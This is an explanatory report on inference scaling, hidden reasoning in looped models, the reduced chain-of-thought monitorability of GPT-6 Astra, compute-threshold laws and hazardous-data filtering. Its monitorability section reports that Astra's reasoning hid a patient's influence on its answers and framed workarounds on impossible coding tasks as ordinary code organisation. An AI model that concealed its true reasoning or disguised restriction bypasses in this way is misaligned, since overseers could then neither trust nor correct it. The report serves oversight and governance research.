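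The estimate from the wider set of tests is rough because many of them were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, so there was little data on where it begins to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer tests gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary tests, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, it was 43 minutes. Leaving out the tests that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low.

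The underlying scores leave little doubt that the improvement was large. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 1% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require finding a rule from a few examples, while Astra solved 55%. The score rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 44% to 100% on a test of causal reasoning. The gains were smaller on sudoku, from 25% to 31%, and on crosswords, from 14% to 24%.

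A time horizon reflects stored knowledge as well as hidden derivation, because a problem that takes a person half an hour may take a model one step if it has stored the right trick. But some of the results are hard to explain by storage. On a task that requires following a chain of up to ten lookups, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Adding irrelevant text, the numbers from 1 to 500, to the prompt raised Astra's mathematics score by 12 points. Astra apparently does much more multi-step work without writing it out than earlier models, but nobody has shown how much of the 15 to 40 minute time horizon that accounts for.

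### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a monitor could learn less from Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI did not ask the model to hide anything in these tests. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing before acting. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap mostly closed for longer ones.

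The gap did not close everywhere. In the diagnosis test, the patient's own opinion still influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought looked like an independent medical argument. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often described its own as bypassing a restriction. The UK institute also found Astra's reasoning more compressed, with more unclear phrases, though still generally understandable.

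Astra was easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from actions and final answers alone. In the diagnosis test, for example, Astra's answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often. But a monitor with access to everything still generally did worse with Astra, so the clearer answers did not make up for the missing reasoning.

The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026), following a report in *The Information*, wrote that Astra uses recurrent depth and that part of its chain of thought is therefore not in natural language. That description could mislead, because a model with recurrent depth can still write an ordinary chain of thought. Every language model does unwritten computation between tokens, and recurrent depth adds more of it.

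Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper and now at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to more intelligent models and not to "architecture changes". In the system card, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that it is "quite confident" architecture does not explain Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. That ability is a different property from monitorability.

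In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why the company can rely less and less on reading chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, some of which developers have to supervise. They have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them more capable without any written reasoning. Pachocki has also said that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

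Sheffield and colleagues reply that this figure is compatible with a significant effect. OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Open models have barely become deeper since GPT-4, so even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. Sheffield and colleagues say only that the public evidence is consistent with architecture being the cause. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary, expresses alarm at OpenAI's results but notes that some people read too much into the reports about recurrent depth.

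The two explanations are compatible, since extra depth is one way to make a model more capable in each pass. Astra's large gains on chains of lookups resemble what Zhu and colleagues found when they looped small models, but better training could produce such gains too. A fair test would be to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare how much each can do without writing out its reasoning. If Astra has loops, OpenAI could also run it with fewer of them. Until someone publishes such a test, greater depth is a plausible contributor to Astra's gains, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much it contributes.

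Since the gap narrows at greater length, having the model write more may be a partial remedy. Pachocki mentioned this option to reporters, along with monitoring a model's internal states, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Extra text would help only if it contained reasoning that the model actually uses. A model trained just to write more might reason silently and then add an explanation.

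### What looped models do in their extra passes

The internal states of looped models may be easier to monitor than their reputation suggests. Each pass through the loop ends where the model would normally choose a token, so researchers can read off which token it would have chosen at that point. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues did this in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (October 2026) for eight open models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, including four versions of Ouro.

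In six of the eight models, the first pass settled 76–89% of the tokens in the answer. Later passes mostly increased the model's confidence in the same choice. Huginn, the main exception, settled a third of its tokens on the first pass and needed 8 to 11 passes to settle 90%. The models did not change their token choices noticeably more often on harder mathematics problems.

Extra passes did not always help either. The researchers had each model predict the next word of its prompt after every pass. The basic Ouro models did best after three or four passes, while the versions trained to write a chain of thought usually did best after one or two and then got worse. Only Huginn kept improving over many passes.

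These results count against the idea that small looped models routinely do long hidden reasoning in their loops. But most words in an answer are easy to predict from the words before them, so an average over all tokens could hide a few where the loops matter a lot. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic models clearly needed their loops when they had to answer immediately. The preferred token is also only a small part of the information in an internal state. The study does not show what Astra, a far more capable model, does between tokens.

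### Disclosing a model's design

Outsiders can't settle the argument about Astra because they don't know its design. Korbak and colleagues had already recommended that developers publish monitorability results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer that adopts a design whose reasoning people cannot read should record why. If monitorability declines during training, the developer could release an earlier version of the model.

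Sheffield and colleagues add that developers should report opaque serial depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 has the right form, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't calculate the multiple. For models that can vary their number of loops, Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure. Reporting depth this way would reveal little else about a model's design, and a company could calculate the figure before training, when the design is easiest to change.

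OpenAI has not committed to a figure of this kind. Its system card says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. As Gizmodo points out, OpenAI does not explain how it would define the limit.

A model's low depth would not show where its stored answers came from. A developer could train a very deep model that reasons mostly in its internal states, then use its outputs to train a shallow one. The shallow model might acquire skills that it could never have developed by reasoning in readable text. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies also disclose whether and how they use deep models as teachers.

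## Rules and safeguards that look only at training

Much AI oversight focuses on the trained model. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and some remove hazardous material from its training text. These measures can all miss abilities that appear only when a model thinks for longer or has documents to read.

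### What the laws count

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, published by the AI Act Service Desk, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. By the earlier formula for training computation, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has enforced these duties since 2 August 2026 and can impose fines.

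California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). According to the bill text from the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act uses the same threshold and defines a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states count the computation used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. The EU's *Recital 111*, also from the AI Act Service Desk, adds the generation of synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not name. None of the three counts the computation a model uses to answer its users, so a model that writes a hundred tokens per answer can have the same legal status as one that writes a million.

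Small models can therefore become very capable while staying far below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. A model with 3 billion parameters, the size of VibeThinker-3B, would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach it.

The EU Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. California's threshold has no such exception. But the California Legislature (2025), in *California SB 53*, recognised that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

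### Computation after release and computation inside training

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives the best-known argument that longer thinking weakens these thresholds. He distinguishes between inference (running a trained model) for users after release and inference that a developer uses to train the next model.

For inference after release, Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much computation per answer. The numbers follow from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten,

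effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference.

With four extra orders of magnitude of compute at run time, a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). That is well above California's threshold, although the model's actual training compute would be only a tenth of the EU's threshold.

The extra ability from longer thinking takes computation every time someone uses it. If each answer needs 100 times as much, the same chips can serve only 1% as many requests. Stealing a model also becomes less attractive, because the thief still has to pay to run it. But someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks could pay for 100,000 times as much computation on those alone. A training threshold is therefore most likely to fail for rare, high-stakes uses.

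If developers use the extra inference during training, the model keeps the gains and doesn't need long reasoning to use them. Ord's main example is *iterated distillation and amplification*, which distills reasoning into the model over many rounds. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned this way. After 40 days, its estimated rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, which is still professional level. A language model improved like this could be cheap to run in very large numbers.

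The EU threshold would probably cover such a model, since the computation happens before release. Ord worries that outsiders might not know the model exists, because the EU's duties apply when a company places a model on the market. This gap may be narrower, because the European Commission says a provider must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market if a product sold to others depends on it. A model that a company uses only for its own research might still go unnoticed.

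Nobody had publicly shown that this loop works for general language models when Ord wrote, and it could stop producing gains after a few rounds. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the price of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a factor of about 73 a year. That makes it cheaper to generate long worked solutions for training, but does not show that any company has made the loop work.

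### Whether training thresholds still work

In an analysis of public test results, Ruiloba Portilla defends training-compute thresholds against the first half of Ord's argument. Models trained with more computation scored higher at every inference budget, and longer thinking eventually stopped helping. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the highest scores still require a lot of training. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations.

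The analysis also estimates how much extra thinking is needed to make up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Even 14 probably overstates the extra computation, since models with less training tend to be smaller and use less computation per token. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and dates, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates.

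Both figures are close to Ord's rule. Making up for three orders of magnitude of training would take about 3,000 times as much inference at a factor of 14 and about 16,000 times as much at a factor of 25, compared with Ord's figure of 10,000. The disagreement is about whether any single model can use that much extra thinking. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini on one test, but those are different models, so part of o3's higher score came from its training. Snell and colleagues' results also suggest that extra inference stops making up for less training on problems a small model almost never solves.

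Ord does not recommend abandoning thresholds. In the February 2025 version, Ord warned that inference after release could "derail" governance by training thresholds, but by October had softened this to "potentially undermine". Models above the threshold also gain from longer thinking, so the most capable models will probably still be above it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues similarly that thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine first but cannot govern what happens after training.

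A law could add run-time computation to the total it counts. Ord objects that the present thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas this one would depend on how each person used the model. A law could instead set a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to use long reasoning, but this would cover many more models and make the threshold harder to apply. Ord also suggests judging models by their capability when tested with ample run-time computation, which EU law would allow but SB 53 would not.

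In *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Caparelli Piochi proposed three additions that regulators could make to the EU's code of practice. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model. They would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget as well as at lower ones. For high-risk uses, they would also keep the full written reasoning for auditors, though these logs help only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

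Caparelli Piochi's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 operations of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can compete with a leading one, but weaker evidence about the effect of longer inference, because R1 also benefited from better training methods.

A declared limit per call would leave a large gap for agents. As Caparelli Piochi notes, one task can involve hundreds of calls. An agent could make 200 calls of 30,000 tokens each and use 6 million tokens without any call breaking the limit. A declaration would therefore need to cover the whole task. Declared limits would also be hard to apply to open models, which anyone can run with a different budget, and they would miss small models that learned their skills from the outputs of larger ones.

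Regulators could instead monitor or limit how people use models. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to do this and found that fifteen could build on technology already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider having cloud companies look for unusual surges in computation. They doubt that misuse would stand out, since legitimate customers use long reasoning too. They add that monitoring content raises privacy problems.

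### Testing a model at several budgets

A test at one reasoning budget shows how a model performs only at that budget. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* uses published results at several budgets to estimate how much such a test could miss. It compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes was the starting point for 3.7. The table separates the newer model's gain at equal answer length from its further gain when it reasoned for longer.

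| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

The longest reasoning on MATH was about 30 times the original length. A tester who limited the newer model to short answers would have seen less than a fifth of its improvement on MATH. The result comes from one pair of models and three tests, all in mathematics or science, where long reasoning helps most.

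Testers cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount to a short-budget score. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took about nine times as much computation to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks, the smaller model gained more. These results rest on only two effort levels per model, but they suggest that testers have to measure the effect of a larger budget for each model and type of task. On closed-book questions about single facts, scores often level off early, as described in earlier sections.

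Repeated attempts can matter as much as longer ones. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 3% of the time. A tester who makes 20 independent attempts has a 54% chance of seeing no successes, while a user who makes 200 attempts has a 99.8% chance of at least one. The user still has to recognise the success, which is easier with a program than with a written plan.

OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro separately from GPT-5.5 because Pro's use of parallel computation could change the results. The same reasoning applies when outsiders build their own system that runs a model many times and chooses among the attempts. The model's developer may never have tested that system.

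Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do. A useful report would give scores at several budgets, spaced by factors of two or ten, up to the largest that person could afford. It would state the total tokens and number of attempts for a whole task, how the system chose its final answer, and which tools and documents it had. It should also show whether the score was still rising at the highest budget, because if it was, the test has not found the model's limit.

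Even a thorough report can go out of date when someone finds a better way to use the same model. Goemans and colleagues suggest retesting released models as new methods appear, and forecasting scores at budgets too large to test. They consider forecasting more promising for larger inference budgets than for new tools, since scores often follow a regular curve as the budget grows. But extending the curve is risky near a plateau, and a new search method can move the plateau.

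### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training text

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers used a list of keywords to find documents that might contain hazardous biology, then used a trained classifier to decide which of those to remove. Models trained on the filtered data did poorly on questions about the removed subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

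The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They resisted more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

The distinction between encoding and recall probably explains this. A safeguard added later may only stop a model from producing facts that remain in its parameters, so a little training can bring them back. A filtered model can still learn them, but it has to start from the beginning. By the usual formula, training a model this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the EU threshold. A well-equipped group could train for much longer if it had enough suitable text.

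A much easier way around the filter is to supply the hazardous information in the prompt, as a search tool might do. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information supplied this way. This agrees with the earlier results on retrieval, since filtering removes stored facts but leaves the ability to understand a document. Goemans and colleagues raise a related problem for testers. A government may hold restricted data that the developer has never seen, so the developer cannot test what the model would do with it.

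What a filter removes from the training data determines how far longer thinking could undo it. If the filter removes every trace of an arbitrary fact, the model cannot recover that fact by thinking longer. But if it removes every document that states a conclusion that follows from ordinary science, the premises may remain in textbooks that the model needs for legitimate work. The model could then derive the conclusion, as Chaudhry and colleagues' model did with invented facts.

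Resistance to further training therefore does not show that a model cannot work out what the filter removed. To test whether it can, researchers could compare filtered and unfiltered models at several reasoning budgets, without search, on questions whose answers can be derived from permitted material. If the gap narrowed as the budget grew, the filter would be delaying the model more than preventing it from reaching the answers. The test would be most informative with stronger reasoning models, since a model with 6.9 billion parameters may fail at a long derivation even when it has all the premises.

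Removing the premises as well would make derivation harder, but it would also take away knowledge that students, doctors and researchers need. Filtering is better suited to specific details that are hard to infer and have few legitimate uses. A developer that relies on filtering also has to control what the model can search, which is possible for a hosted service but not for a model that anyone can download and connect to their own documents.
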